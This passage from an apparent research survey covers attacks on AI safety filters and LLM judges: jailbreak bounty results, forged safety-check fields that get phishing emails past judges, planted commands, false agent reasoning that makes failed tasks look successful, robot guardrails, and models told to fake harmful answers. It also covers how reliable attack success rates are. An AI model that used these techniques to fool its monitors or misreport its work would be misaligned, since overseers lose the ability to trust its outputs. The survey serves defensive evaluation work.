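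In the final version, the first stage is a linear probe, which takes a weighted sum of the guarded model's internal activations. It adds almost no computation, because the model has already computed the activations to write its answer. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to a second classifier, and a weighted average of the two scores then determined the verdict. On attempts collected from earlier tests, the scores of two ordinary classifiers agreed more closely with each other than the probe's scores did with those of an ordinary classifier. This helps explain why combining the probe with a classifier worked better than using either alone.

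The table compares the four designs. A high-risk attack is one that got answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, with at least half the detail that a model without safeguards gives.

| Design | Computation (older design = 100) | Real traffic refused | High-risk attacks found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output filters | 100 | 0.073% | 13 in 695,000 attempts |
| One filter for the whole exchange | 150 | 0.038% | 2 in 226,000 attempts |
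| Two stages | 27.8 | 0.036% | 5 in 569,000 attempts |
| Two stages with a probe | 3.5 | 0.050% | 1 in 198,000 attempts |

The saving in computation is the clearest gain. The new design explains little of the fall in refusals, because the older design, as Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt it for this comparison, already refused only 0.073%. The robustness figures rest on very few successful attacks. At the older design's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce between three and four high-risk attacks on average, but would produce one or none by chance more than 10% of the time. The three newer designs together had 8 in about 993,000 attempts, which is better evidence that they are harder to break than the older one.

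Participants in the bounty programmes found no universal jailbreak for either two-stage design. Experts outside those programmes have since used automated tools and a great deal of effort to find universal jailbreaks for the first design, which Anthropic had run on real traffic. The failure to find one for the final version in an estimated 1,736 hours of attacks is therefore weak evidence that none exists. The experts' success supports an earlier warning by McKenzie and colleagues that time-limited human testing could severely overestimate a system's security.

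Evading the filters can also make the model's answers worse. Cunningham and colleagues applied two attacks of the type that had worked against the older filters to a set of difficult science questions. Claude Opus 4 answered 74.2% correctly without an attack, and 49% and 32.3% with the two attacks. The difference between the two attacks suggests that a better attack could reduce accuracy less.

### Rising effort and eventual success

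Experts at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) test the safeguards of leading models. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) states that they found universal jailbreaks in every system they tested. It also states that finding jailbreaks for biological misuse took 40 times as long for one model as for another released six months earlier. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025), a member of the institute, gives the times as 10 minutes for the earlier model and 7 hours for the later one.

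These gains don't extend equally to all kinds of harm. Davies reports that jailbreaking one model took about 5 hours for biological misuse but about 10 minutes for other kinds of harm. He attributes the improvement to developers' effort and investment, for instance in separate classifiers, rather than to more capable models. Across the models tested, scores on capability benchmarks explained only about 10% of the variation in resistance to jailbreaks. This only loosely supports the prediction that accuracy gives little protection, because the benchmarks measured the guarded models rather than the filters.

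AISI's and Anthropic's times aren't directly comparable. AISI's 7 hours is the time specialists needed to break a system. In Anthropic's bounty programme, the only high-risk attack on the final version took 30 hours to find and fell short of a universal jailbreak. Neither figure includes the time other people spent without finding anything.

Seven hours of work is enough to put off most casual users, but it is less than a working day for an expert. If the attack is universal and gets shared, only the first person has to do that work. Whether the attack took ten minutes or seven hours to find makes little difference to people who copy it, until the developer notices it and retrains the filter.

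Filters that only prevent universal jailbreaks can still be worth having. Sharma and colleagues illustrate this with a simple model of a process with many steps, in which an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step. If there are ten independent steps, the chance of getting all ten answers is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. A universal jailbreak would remove this protection, because the same jailbreak would work at every step.

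The bounty programmes may also make evasion look easier than it is for a real attacker, since participants had permission to keep trying after thousands of refusals. Hosseini and colleagues proposed in 2017 that a system should temporarily block users who fail repeatedly. Blocking makes any search that has to run on the deployed filter harder, but it does much less against someone who prepares the attack elsewhere. The version of McKenzie and colleagues' attack that reached 33% without access to the pipeline needed at most 40 queries to the target per request.

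## Does robustness depend on the judge or on what it is asked to judge?

Anthropic, AISI, and McKenzie and colleagues tested different filters with different attacks, so we can't tell from their results which kind of judge is hardest to fool. Li and colleagues made a more direct comparison by sending the same attacked inputs to eight systems. Six were general judges: Jev, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol, and three open GLM models. The other two, Meta's Llama Guard 3 and Prompt Guard 2, are classifiers built for filtering.

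### The same inputs for eight judges

The study covers four tasks, mostly with 100 cases per condition:

- Input moderation: is a user's request harmful?
- Injection detection: does the output of a tool contain an instruction meant to redirect the assistant?
- Tool routing: should the assistant finish the user's task or take an action that the attacker wants?
- Phishing detection: is an email phishing or legitimate?

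Li and colleagues call the first three tasks rule-based, because the right label depends on whether the text matches a listed hazard or contains an instruction. They call phishing detection judgment-based, because no single cue determines the label and the judge has to weigh the sender, links, urgency and tone together. The table shows the results without an attack.

| Judge | Harmful requests caught | Harmless requests flagged | Clean flip rate, moderation | Phishing caught | Clean flip rate, phishing |
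|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 79% | 27% | 1.0% | 62% | 0.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 79% | 15% | 7.5% | 64% | 4.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 81% | 17% | 5.5% | 61% | 5.2% |
| GLM-5.3 | 88% | 12% | 5.8% | 79% | 3.3% |
| GLM-5.2 | 81% | 9% | 4.8% | 77% | 3.5% |
| GLM-5.1 | 89% | 12% | 8.6% | 81% | 1.5% |
| Llama Guard 3 | – | – | – | 52% | 0.0% |

The detection and false alarm rates are uncertain by about 5 to 10 percentage points either way. The GLM judges' lead on phishing exceeds this uncertainty, but most of the differences in detecting harmful requests do not. On phishing, the six general judges flagged at most 1% of legitimate emails, while Llama Guard 3 flagged 10%.

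The general judges also caught 95–98% of injections without a false alarm. Llama Guard 3 caught only 30%, probably because its categories cover harmful content, not instructions hidden in a tool's output. The larger version of Prompt Guard 2, which Meta trained to detect injections and jailbreaks, caught 64% of the injections after the researchers lowered its threshold, but only 16% of the harmful requests used for the moderation task. So even without an attack, a purpose-built classifier's accuracy depends heavily on whether the task matches its training.

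### Asking for reasons instead of instructions

Most attacks on input moderation had little effect. Orders to the judge and claims of a good motive got at most 6% of any judge's blocked requests through, and burying a request in thousands of tokens of harmless text got at most 5% through. Resending a message unchanged changes about as many of the LLM judges' verdicts.

Translating the requests into Chinese got 8–14% of them past each of the six judges. In a first run, 8% got past Jev and 23–38% got past the LLM judges, but the model that translated the requests had silently refused 43% of them. The gap disappeared once every request had a translation.

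The exception was the sentence that asked only why someone might make the harmful request. It got more than half of the blocked requests past both GPT judges, but only 15–28% past the GLM judges and 9% past Jev. The sentence combined a purpose (a slide for safety training) with a request for a general explanation. Li and colleagues then tested the two parts separately.

| Judge | Purpose only | Explanation only | Both |
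|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 0% | 0% | 9% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 6% | 56% | 56% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 5% | 57% | 54% |
| GLM-5.3 | 1% | 53% | 26% |
| GLM-5.2 | 0% | 55% | 26% |
| GLM-5.1 | 0% | 32% | 15% |

When the sentence asked only for an explanation, GLM-5.3 and GLM-5.2 passed about as many requests as the GPT judges. Adding a purpose that mentioned safety training halved the GLM models' pass rates, perhaps because it marked the topic as dangerous. Their apparent advantage over the GPT judges therefore depended on a detail of the wording.

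Only the two parts together got past Jev, but the explanation request alone came close. It lowered Jev's average severity rating from 2.53 to 2.23, and the threshold for blocking is 2. The purpose-only results are harder to interpret because that version also asked for full detail, which could have cancelled out any benefit the purpose gave the attack.

Li and colleagues caution that passing such a message may be correct. They think Jev rates the harmful request inside the message, while the LLM judges rate the answer that the message asks for. If so, the gap between 56% and 9% may come from different readings of the question rather than different robustness. Jev's stricter reading may also explain why it flagged 27% of harmless requests.

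### Forged verdicts on phishing emails

Jev accepts structured data, so an attacker might add a field that looks like the result of an earlier safety check. Li and colleagues tried eight such forgeries on input moderation, and none got a blocked request past Jev. On phishing detection, one of these forgeries got 19% of previously flagged emails past Jev, and another, which imitated a verdict from a separate moderation service, got 24% through. Combining the two, which they tried only on phishing, raised this to 29%. Forgeries that only claimed authority, such as approval by an administrator, got 3–5% through, so a false verdict on the content seems to matter more than who supposedly gave it.

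These rates count only the 62 phishing emails that Jev flagged without an attack, so the 29% is 18 emails. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 18% to 40%, which is too wide to rank the combined forgery above the others. The same forgery got 33% past GPT-6 Astra, 28% past GPT-5.6 Sol and 8–11% past the GLM judges. If each judge still misses the emails it missed without an attack, Jev and the two GPT judges would each catch 43 or 44 of the 100 phishing emails under this attack, while the GLM judges would catch about 69 to 75.

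The highest attack success rate in the study was against Llama Guard 3. Adding a statement that the email was a training example made it miss 62% of the phishing emails it had caught before, leaving about 20 of the 100 emails caught. Noise can't explain the drop, because Llama Guard 3 gave the same verdict whenever an email was resent. The same statement had no effect on Jev and succeeded 0% to 28% of the time against the LLM judges. In injection detection, it raised the share of injections that Prompt Guard 2 flagged from 66% to 100%. Li and colleagues suggest that a model trained to detect injections treats a comment about the input as a sign of an attack.

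### Rules, judgments and other explanations

Two forgeries that never worked against Jev on moderation got 19% and 24% of flagged emails past it on phishing, a difference too large to be chance. It is much less certain that the distinction between rules and judgments explains the difference. Li and colleagues tried the forgeries on only two of their four tasks, so the comparison is between one rule-based task and one collection of English emails. Moderation also isn't purely rule-based, since one of its questions is how much harm could result.

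The threshold for a successful attack also differs between the tasks. A harmful request passes only if the probability of every listed hazard falls below 0.35, while an email passes once the probability of phishing falls below 0.5. An attack that lowered a probability from 0.9 to 0.4 would therefore succeed on phishing and fail on moderation.

The moderation requests were also mostly clear cases. Of the 79 that Jev blocked, only 5 were within 0.2 of the blocking threshold. Even without an attack, Jev missed 38% of the phishing emails, so it may have only narrowly caught many of the others. Forged fields could change the verdict in such close cases whether or not the task has a rule. The GLM judges' results fit this explanation. These judges were the most accurate on phishing, and the forgeries worked only slightly better against them on phishing than on moderation.

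Li and colleagues' attacks may also have been too weak to show how easily Jev can be fooled on moderation. Their adaptive search had only nine phrases to choose from and was limited to eight queries per request. Out of 50 requests, it got 5 past Jev and 11 past GPT-6 Astra, a difference that could be due to chance.

*JevAdvBench* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) attacked the same version of Jev with a much stronger search. Another language model proposed edits, received Jev's response and tried again, usually for up to 96 queries. The test has 862 questions from 71 scenarios, including moderation, customer support and checks on an agent's use of tools. The attacks reversed 46.3% of Jev's correct decisions, whereas only 0.17% of its answers were wrong when questions were simply sent again. Jev was far more vulnerable to planted commands and flawed arguments than to small changes of wording.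 Commands to ignore the question reversed 92.0% of correct decisions, and flawed arguments for a wrong answer, which contained no command, reversed 77.2%. Replacing words with synonyms reversed 9.1%.

In Li and colleagues' test, orders to the judge reversed at most 1% of Jev's decisions to block. Searching for an edit that works explains part of the gap. On a sample of the same questions, Hu and colleagues found that the first proposed edit reversed 13.1% of decisions, while the full search reversed 43.2%. But planted commands succeeded on the first try about a quarter of the time, so the questions or the tailoring of the commands must also contribute to the gap.

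The 46.3% figure is reliable only if the attacks left the right answers unchanged. Hu and colleagues checked this mainly with language models, which a misleading argument could also have fooled. Most of the reference answers were Jev's own stable answers, although three other AI agents agreed with nearly all of them.

Hu and colleagues also got a request past a Jev-based moderation filter in Agentgateway, an open-source program that sits between users and language models. Without an attack, the filter rejected a well-known jailbreak request in all three trials, scoring it 2.5 against a threshold of 2. When they added an argument that the request was ordinary, the average score fell to 1.8 and the request passed all three times. They had developed the argument against a different question. The test used only one request, so how often the attack would work is unknown, but it shows that Jev's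 robustness on moderation has limits.

The two studies' results also differ on whether human review would catch Jev's errors. In Li and colleagues' test, the sentence about motives got 7 requests past Jev, but Jev's confidence in its severity rating was low for all 7, so a rule that sends low-confidence cases to a person would have caught them. Hu and colleagues tested such a rule, with a confidence threshold of 0.8, on questions that Jev had answered correctly and confidently before the attack. Under attack, 41.3% of the answers fell below the threshold, but 13.8% were wrong and still confident enough to be acted on automatically.

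### Judges of an agent's actions

An agent is a language model that acts, for example by using software or controlling a robot. A judge of actions needs more context than a judge of text. In *OSGuard* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate computers, the judge receives the user's instruction, the current state of the screen and the proposed action. It can allow the action or block it as either unrelated or unsafe. The judge's prompt in *JEV as a Judge for Agent Trace Security* (2026) separates two questions: whether the agent stayed within what the user permitted, and whether it did something unsafe, even if the user asked for it. Answering these questions seems closer to detecting phishing than to matching a list of hazards.

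Li and colleagues' tool-routing task is simpler, since the judge only chooses between the user's task and the attacker's action. No judge chose the attacker's action more than 1% of the time, so the judges look equally robust if we count only changed decisions. But an injected instruction raised the average probability that Jev gave to the attacker's action by 0.064, compared with at most 0.015 for the LLM judges. Li and colleagues can't tell whether Jev is easier to sway or only more sensitive to small changes near zero.

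*Decision Hijacking* (Wu and Lim, 2026) studied a similar task in more detail. It took 510 cases from InjecAgent, the public test set that Li and colleagues also used, and gave Jev three actions to choose from. The original attacks raised the average probability of the attacker's action by 0.043, but Jev chose that action in only 9 cases, or 1.8%. Adding an order to ignore all earlier instructions reduced this to zero. After an automatic search with 24 more queries per case, the highest probability found averaged 0.084, up from 0.043, but the success rate rose to only 3.5%.

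The few successes came mostly from cases where Jev already gave the safe and the harmful action similar probabilities, or where the attacker controlled most of the tool's output. The search succeeded in about 17 of these 42 cases, but in only one of the other 468. Wu and Lim present this analysis as exploratory, but it fits the explanation that an attack mainly changes decisions that are already close. When Jev rated agents' records, Liu and colleagues' phrases similarly lowered every unsafe record's rating but changed only a minority of verdicts.

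The 3.5% is hard to reconcile with the 92.0% that Hu and colleagues report for planted commands. Both studies used the same version of Jev, so the difference must come from the questions or the attacks. Wu and Lim's search chose from 72 fixed combinations of wording, while Hu and colleagues let a language model write freely. Wu and Lim's input also always included the user's request, so Jev could check each action against it. Running the stronger search on the tool-routing cases would show how much of the difference comes from the task, but nobody has done this yet.

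Guard models may be less robust here than the routing results suggest. According to *ToolSafe* (2026), most guard models recognise unsafe tool calls well when the user's request is malicious. They do much worse when the malicious instruction comes from an injection, and many then also flag harmless calls. *Trust No Tool* (2026) reports that fields that merely look like safety settings seem to lower a judge's estimate of the risk, a weakness that resembles the forged verdicts on phishing.

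### Misleading accounts of an agent's work

Some judges assess a whole trajectory, the record of everything an agent saw, wrote and did, and they make errors even without an attacker. The judge in *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (2026) chose the first of two trajectories in about 60% of comparisons. *BabelJudge* (2026) lists other biases, including a preference for longer trajectories and a failure to notice calls to tools that don't exist.

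Many agents write down their reasoning before each action, and the judge often reads it. *Gaming the Judge* (2026) tested whether false reasoning can make a failed task look successful. The researchers collected 800 trajectories of agents using websites and had a language model rewrite the reasoning, leaving the screenshots and actions unchanged. A failed task was therefore still a failure, so the right verdict is not in doubt as it is in the moderation results. In one example, an agent selected the wrong date for a hotel booking, and the rewritten reasoning claimed that the website had confirmed the correct date. The judge changed its verdict from failure to success, although the record of the click showed the mistake.

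Nine models served as judges. For GPT-4o, false claims of progress raised the share of failed tasks judged successful by 27.3 percentage points, from about 29% to 56%, and reversed 41.8% of its correct "failure" verdicts. The paper's headline increase of "up to 90%" is relative to the starting rate. Some newer models were less affected. For Claude Sonnet 4, blaming the website for problems that had never occurred added 7.8 points, and for OpenAI's o4-mini the largest increase mentioned is about 7.5 points. Making the reasoning sound more confident, without any new claims, typically added 5 to 10 points, so most of the effect came from the false claims rather than the rewording.

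A judge's accuracy on the original trajectories was a poor guide to how easily false reasoning misled it, as the theory predicts for adversarial examples. But these rewrites needed no search, and a person who checked the actions could spot the false claims, so the error looks more like misplaced trust in the agent's reasoning, which is normally useful. Warning GPT-4o not to trust the agent's account reduced the increase from 27 to 18 points. Hiding the reasoning prevents the attack, but it also made judges miss more real successes, by up to about 13 points for o4-mini.

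The experiment imposed the false reasoning from outside, so it doesn't measure how often agents would produce it themselves. In a smaller test on 50 tasks, the researchers told one agent to describe its problems honestly and another to play them down. Both completed about the same share of tasks, but two judges overestimated the second agent's success rate by 19.6 and 22.9 percentage points. All the judges in the study date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may check agents' actions more carefully.

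### Guards for robots

*Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared six guards for a robot in a simulated household, with GPT-4o planning the robot's actions. The researchers applied five attacks to 300 unsafe instructions, such as ones that would start a fire, and measured false alarms on 300 safe ones. The table shows averages over the five attacks for some of the guards, all in versions that read only text. AgentSpec applies fixed rules without a trained model and is included here for comparison.

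| Guard, and what it checks | Unsafe instructions not stopped | Harm occurred in the simulator | Safe instructions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guard | – | 47.7% | – |
| Llama Guard 3 Vision, instruction | 40.0% | 20.1% | 2.7% |
| Llama Guard 3 Vision, plan | 44.4% | 21.2% | 21.7% |
| EMBGuard, plan | 38.0% | 19.6% | 31.1% |
| AgentSpec, each action | 80.5% | 35.6% | 3.4% |
| RoboSafe, each action | 7.2% | 5.8% | 91.0% |

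RoboSafe stopped about 93% of the unsafe instructions and 91% of the safe ones, so it hardly distinguished between them, although it looks the most robust in the first two columns alone. When Llama Guard 3 Vision checked instructions, it missed 40% of the unsafe ones but distinguished them from safe ones much better than RoboSafe did.

Llama Guard 3 Vision's average failure rate was about the same whether it checked the instruction or the plan, but the rate varied less between attacks when it checked the plan. Across the five attacks, the share it failed to stop ranged from 15% to 67% for text instructions and from 41% to 48% for plans. EMBGuard showed the same pattern, with 8–65% for instructions and 35–43% for plans. This is probably because the attacker words the instruction but the robot's own model writes the plan, so the attacker's wording reaches the guard only indirectly. In these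 tests, the same guard was vulnerable to different attacks depending on what it checked.

Extra information did not help either guard. When Llama Guard 3 Vision received the robot's camera image along with the plan, it failed to stop 66% of unsafe instructions, up from 44%, while its false alarm rate fell from 22% to 12%. Wang and colleagues suggest that ordinary household objects in the image dilute the signs of danger in the text.

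There is little evidence on attacks against judges of plans. Wang and colleagues attacked the model that plans the robot's actions and did not adapt their attacks to each guard. The rates they report also include unsafe instructions that a guard would have missed without any attack, so these rates don't measure how much an attacker gains by targeting the guard itself.

Results for RoboGuard, another of the six guards, varied widely between settings. RoboGuard uses a language model to turn general safety rules into specific ones for each scene. In *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (2025), its developers report that it reduced the success of two attacks from 82.3% and 92.3% to below 3%, and that attack success rose only slightly when attackers knew how it worked. In Wang and colleagues' household tasks, harm still occurred in 23.9% of attacked cases with RoboGuard, about half the rate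 without a guard. The two studies used different attacks, robots and measures of success, so their results don't contradict each other, but the developers' figure clearly doesn't carry over to the household tasks.

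## How far can reported attack success rates be trusted?

McKenzie and colleagues reported an attack success rate (ASR) of 71% against their pipeline of filters, using an LLM judge to decide which answers counted as harmful. Most studies of attacks on chat models use an LLM judge because people can't read every answer. The ASR is then the share of harmful requests for which the judge flags the attacked model's answer. An attack can raise it by getting the model to give harmful answers, or harmless ones that the judge mistakes for harmful. Experiments on the judges themselves mostly avoid this problem. Zhou and colleagues, for example, put a refusal in front of an unchanged harmful text, so they knew the right verdict in advance.

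The choice of judge can change which model looks weaker. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) cites a jailbreak that had an ASR of 24% on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a rule-based judge, but 64% and 36% with a judge built on ChatGPT.

*How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Yang Gao, 2026) compared four judges with human labels on 596 answers to harmful requests. People considered about 45% of the answers harmful. Gao's figures imply that the HarmBench classifier, a model trained to score jailbreaks, flagged about 53%, while three small general models prompted as judges flagged about 36%, 8% and 3%. Gao did not tune the prompts, so better ones might narrow the gap. But newer, specialised judges also disagree. *MultiBreak* (2026) reports that two guard models differed by about 30% in the attack success rate they gave for the same attacks on two chat models.

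### An attack that gained from false alarms

*A Coin Flip for Safety* ran five attacks on four open models. People graded 6,642 of the resulting answers from 1 (a clear refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and grades of 3 or more counted as harmful. The paper then compared four automatic judges with these grades on 2,746 answers, half of them harmful and half harmless for each combination of model and attack. On average, the judges were right between 50% and 60% of the time, while guessing would be right 50% of the time. The HarmBench classifier's accuracy was 45% on one model's answers to unaltered requests and 58% on another's.

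Moving the judges' thresholds would not have helped much. The AUROC, which does not depend on the threshold, is the probability that a judge gives a random harmful answer a higher score than a random harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5. For JailJudge, another judge trained for this task, the AUROC on answers from Llama-3.1-8B ranged from 0.48 to 0.64, depending on the attack.

Best-of-N, an attack that tries up to 10,000 times per request, had the highest reported attack success rate in one comparison, but the lowest after the researchers corrected for false alarms. With so many attempts, it can fool a judge by chance, even though it wasn't designed to. Suppose a model never gives a harmful answer, but the judge wrongly flags one in 1,000 of its answers. If the judge's errors are independent, 10,000 attempts have a 99.995% chance of producing at least one false success.

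The correction multiplies the reported ASR by the judge's precision, the share of flagged answers that are really harmful. Suppose an attack has a reported ASR of 80%, and people find that only 30% of the flagged answers are harmful. The corrected ASR is 0.80 × 0.30, or 24%. A second attack with a reported ASR of 50% and a precision of 70% would have a corrected ASR of 35%, so the correction would reverse the ranking of the two attacks.

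### What the correction leaves out

Multiplying by precision removes false alarms but ignores harmful answers that the judge missed. The full calculation is

true ASR = F × precision + (1 − F) × m,

where F is the reported ASR and m is the share of unflagged requests that did get a harmful answer. If m is 10% for the first invented attack, its true ASR is 24% + 2% = 26%, so the omission hardly matters. It matters a great deal for a judge that misses most harm. One of the general models in Gao's test flagged 8% of the answers, nearly all of them correctly, so the precision correction would leave its estimate at about 8% when the human figure was 45%.

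Precision measured on one attack also can't correct another attack's ASR. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) gives the relation between the reported rate p and the true rate θ as

p = θ × q₁ + (1 − θ) × (1 − q₀),

where q₁ is the share of harmful answers that the judge flags and 1 − q₀ is the share of harmless answers that it flags. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) uses the example of a judge for which these shares are 90% and 30%. With this judge, an attack that never works has a reported ASR of 30%. One that works 10% of the time has a reported ASR of 36%, and one that works 90% of the time has 84%. So the judge makes weak attacks look stronger and strong attacks look weaker. Its precision is 25% for the weak attack and 96% for the strong one. Applying the 96% to the weak attack would only reduce its ASR from 36% to 35%, although the true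 rate is 10%.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* found that the judges' accuracy varied with both the attack and the attacked model. This is evidence that q₁ and q₀ vary too, so researchers probably can't measure them once and reuse those values to solve the equation for θ for every attack and model.

### Near chance on a selected set

The near-chance accuracy was measured on a difficult selection of answers. People graded only answers that another automatic judge, StrongREJECT, had already scored as harmful, because most attempts end in a refusal and grading all the refusals would have used up the budget. The HarmBench classifier was 90% accurate on Gao's set, which no judge had filtered, but that figure may overstate its accuracy because the set was built to validate this classifier.

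Both figures could be true of one judge. Suppose an attack produces 100 harmful answers and 900 harmless ones, and two judges each flag all the harmful answers and the same 50 harmless ones. Each judge is 95% accurate. Now suppose people grade only the answers the first judge flagged, and the researchers then keep equal numbers of harmful and harmless ones. The second judge flagged all of these answers, so its accuracy on them is 50%. If the judges' errors were unrelated, selecting answers this way would not change the second judge's accuracy on a balanced set. The low accuracies therefore suggest either that the judges share errors or that these attacks produce answers that are unusually hard to judge.

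The selection distorts the corrected ASR less. Precision depends only on flagged answers, so grading those is the right way to measure it. The study can't show how many harmful answers StrongREJECT missed.

The paper's totals also contain a mistake. It lists 1,437 harmful answers as 78% of the sample and 5,205 harmless ones as 22%, but 1,437 is 22% of 6,642. The counts are probably right and the percentages swapped. The researchers report that the number of answers falls from grade 1 to grade 5, so the two harmless grades must contain at least 40% of the answers, not 22%. The conference listing repeats the total of 6,642 but doesn't give the split. If the counts are right, StrongREJECT was correct about only 22% of the answers that people graded.

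### Judges that fail together

The judges also tended to be wrong about the same answers. On answers that all the other judges had misjudged, one judge's accuracy fell from 54% to 17%. The researchers take this as a sign of systematic failures, but selecting hard cases can produce such a drop by itself.

Suppose four judges make independent errors, and each flags 90% of harmful answers and 82% of harmless ones. Each is then right about 54% of a balanced set. Any three of them will all be wrong about 55% of the harmless answers but only 0.1% of the harmful ones. The answers that three judges get wrong are therefore almost all harmless, and the fourth judge is right about 18% of those. A common tendency to flag too much could thus explain practically the whole drop in accuracy, even if no two judges shared a blind spot for particular texts. The same arithmetic applies if half the answers are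 clear and half are confusing. Whatever the cause, several judges may not correct one another. On some kinds of request, the judges in the study agreed almost unanimously and were still mostly wrong.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, studied shared errors without any attack, asking judges which of two answers was better. They express a group of n judges as an equivalent number of independent ones,

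n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ),

where ρ is the average correlation between the judges' errors. Ten judges built from five small open models had a correlation of 0.21, which makes them worth about 3.5 independent judges. Treating their votes as independent made one set of answers look significantly better in 79% of test samples, compared with 52% when each pair of answers counted only once.

Three recent models from different companies, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, were 91–93% accurate on the same kind of comparison. But the correlation between their errors was 0.56, so the three were equivalent to only 1.4 independent judges. On a set of safety comparisons, they averaged 71% accuracy, and their majority vote was right only 68% of the time.

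Hossain and colleagues also tested whether hard cases explain the overlap. They measured each comparison's difficulty by the small models' errors and adjusted for it. The average correlation among all the leading models they tested stayed at 0.47 on the general set and fell from 0.42 to 0.38 on the safety set. However, large models may find different comparisons hard.

Some of the reference labels may also be wrong, and judges that correctly reject the same wrong label would appear to share an error. Suppose each of three judges disagrees with 8% of the labels, and half of those labels are mistakes that all three correctly reject. Even if the judges' real errors were independent, the measured correlation would be about 0.48. So part of the 0.56 correlation could come from wrong labels.

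Other studies also find shared errors but disagree about their source. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that errors overlap more between accurate models, and more between models from the same developer or with the same base architecture. Hossain and colleagues found about as much overlap between models from different companies as between models from the same company. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared LLM judges with Jev, which works differently, and found that the LLM judges repeated nearly all of Jev's confident errors. Shared training or disagreement among the human raters could explain this. These overlaps don't show that an attack developed on one judge will work on another, since a deliberate search may find errors that never appear in ordinary cases.

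### Answers that change style, and answers that fake harm

Judges can also make a model look safer than it is. Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025), in *Know Thy Judge*, had a language model rewrite 100 answers, half of them harmful, in other styles. A person who labelled the new versions without seeing the judges' verdicts agreed almost perfectly with the original labels. Separately, the researchers added harmless text before and after each original answer. The table shows the share of harmful answers each judge missed.

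| Judge | Original answers | Rewritten as a story | Harmless text added before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 12% | 36% | 12% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 50% | 70% | 90% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 4% | 2% | 28% |
| WildGuard | 2% | 12% | 100% |

With 50 harmful answers, each one counts for two percentage points, so WildGuard's rise from 2% to 12% reflects only five answers. The HarmBench classifier's 24-point rise is harder to attribute to chance. This classifier would rate a model that answers in stories as safer than one that gives the same information as a list. WildGuard was the most accurate judge on the original answers but the worst with the added text.

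*Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* (2025) tested whether models can write answers that sound harmful but are deliberately flawed, so that a malicious user could not use them. The researchers told more than 80 models to answer ClearHarm requests this way. One answer described how to make chemicals that don't exist. The fakes fooled all eight judges, including two designed to distinguish a willing answer from an accurate one. More capable models wrote more convincing fakes.

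Linear probes on the models' activations detected fake answers better than judges that read only the text. On three open models, the probes flagged over 99% of the fake answers and less than 5% of ordinary ones. The researchers then ran an automatic attack on a model they had told to give fake answers. The HarmBench classifier scored the results as harmful, so someone relying on it would have reported a successful jailbreak, but a probe classified 96% of those answers as fake.

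These models were following instructions, so the experiment shows that they can fake harmful answers, not how often they do so during real attacks. When given a choice between refusing, complying and faking, some models often faked, while GPT-5 almost never did. That test doesn't show how often models fake without being offered the option. It is still unknown how much faked answers have inflated published success rates.

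The human graders in *A Coin Flip for Safety* judged whether the model was willing to comply, so they could count an answer as harmful even if its instructions would fail. The paper's corrected attack success rate therefore measures how often an attack overcomes a model's refusal. Measuring how often an attacker gets something usable would require graders who can check the facts.

### What a trustworthy attack study reports

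Researchers who report an attack success rate need to state whether they count any compliance as success or only answers with usable information, and how many attempts they allowed per request. Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026) tested 13 judges in *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* and found that the judges rarely changed their verdicts when given a new definition of safety that conflicted with their own. Writing the definition into the judge's prompt is therefore not enough, and people have to apply it to a sample of the answers themselves.

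That sample should be random, cover every combination of attack and model, and include unflagged answers. The margin of error in the corrected ASR depends on the sample's size. For the invented attack with a reported ASR of 80%, grading 100 flagged answers would estimate the 30% precision to within about 9 points, so the corrected ASR could be between 17% and 31%. If people also checked all the answers to 50 unflagged requests and found nothing harmful, the share of misses would probably be below 6%, which would add at most 1.2 points to the corrected ASR.

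Comparing a small sample of a judge's verdicts with human ratings can show whether the judge overcounts or undercounts successful attacks. In *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026), human raters agreed with the main judge on 94.8% of 97 answers, and all five disagreements were harmless answers that the judge had counted as successes. Statistical comparisons should also use the human labels. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) found that significance tests on uncorrected judge scores detect far too many differences that don't exist, while tests corrected with a human-labelled subset keep false findings at the intended rate.

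A study also needs to report the judge's clean flip rate. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found an average of about 14% for two judges on 29 tasks, with rates near zero on many tasks and close to 50% on others. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) measured it with three runs of each prompt and reached the same conclusions with six.

Gao recommends also attacking the judge, with at least one change that leaves the harmful text intact. Putting a refusal before the harmful text reversed 39–88% of the three general models' correct flags but only 0.4% of the HarmBench classifier's. However, a white-box search reversed 21 of 30 confident verdicts by the classifier. An attack guided by a judge's scores may exploit that judge's errors, so the same judge should not also count the successes. Using another judge only partly solves this if the two share errors, so the final count needs human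 labels.

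## How often does an attack found on one judge work on another?

Studies differ widely in how often an attack developed on one model (the surrogate) also works on another. In *The Boy Who Cried Wolf*, Shi, Yin and colleagues (2026) altered images to fool one guard model, and the same images fooled other guards at most 3.7% of the time. In *Targeting Alignment*, Noirot Ferrand, Beugin and colleagues (2025) developed an attack on half of a language model, and it worked on the whole model 70% of the time. The surrogate isn't always a judge. In *Less Diverse, Less Safe*, Nahin, Askari and colleagues (2026) developed jailbreaks on chat models and then tried them on guards.

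| Study and attack | Surrogate → target | Success on surrogate | Success on target | Same base model? | Who decided success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
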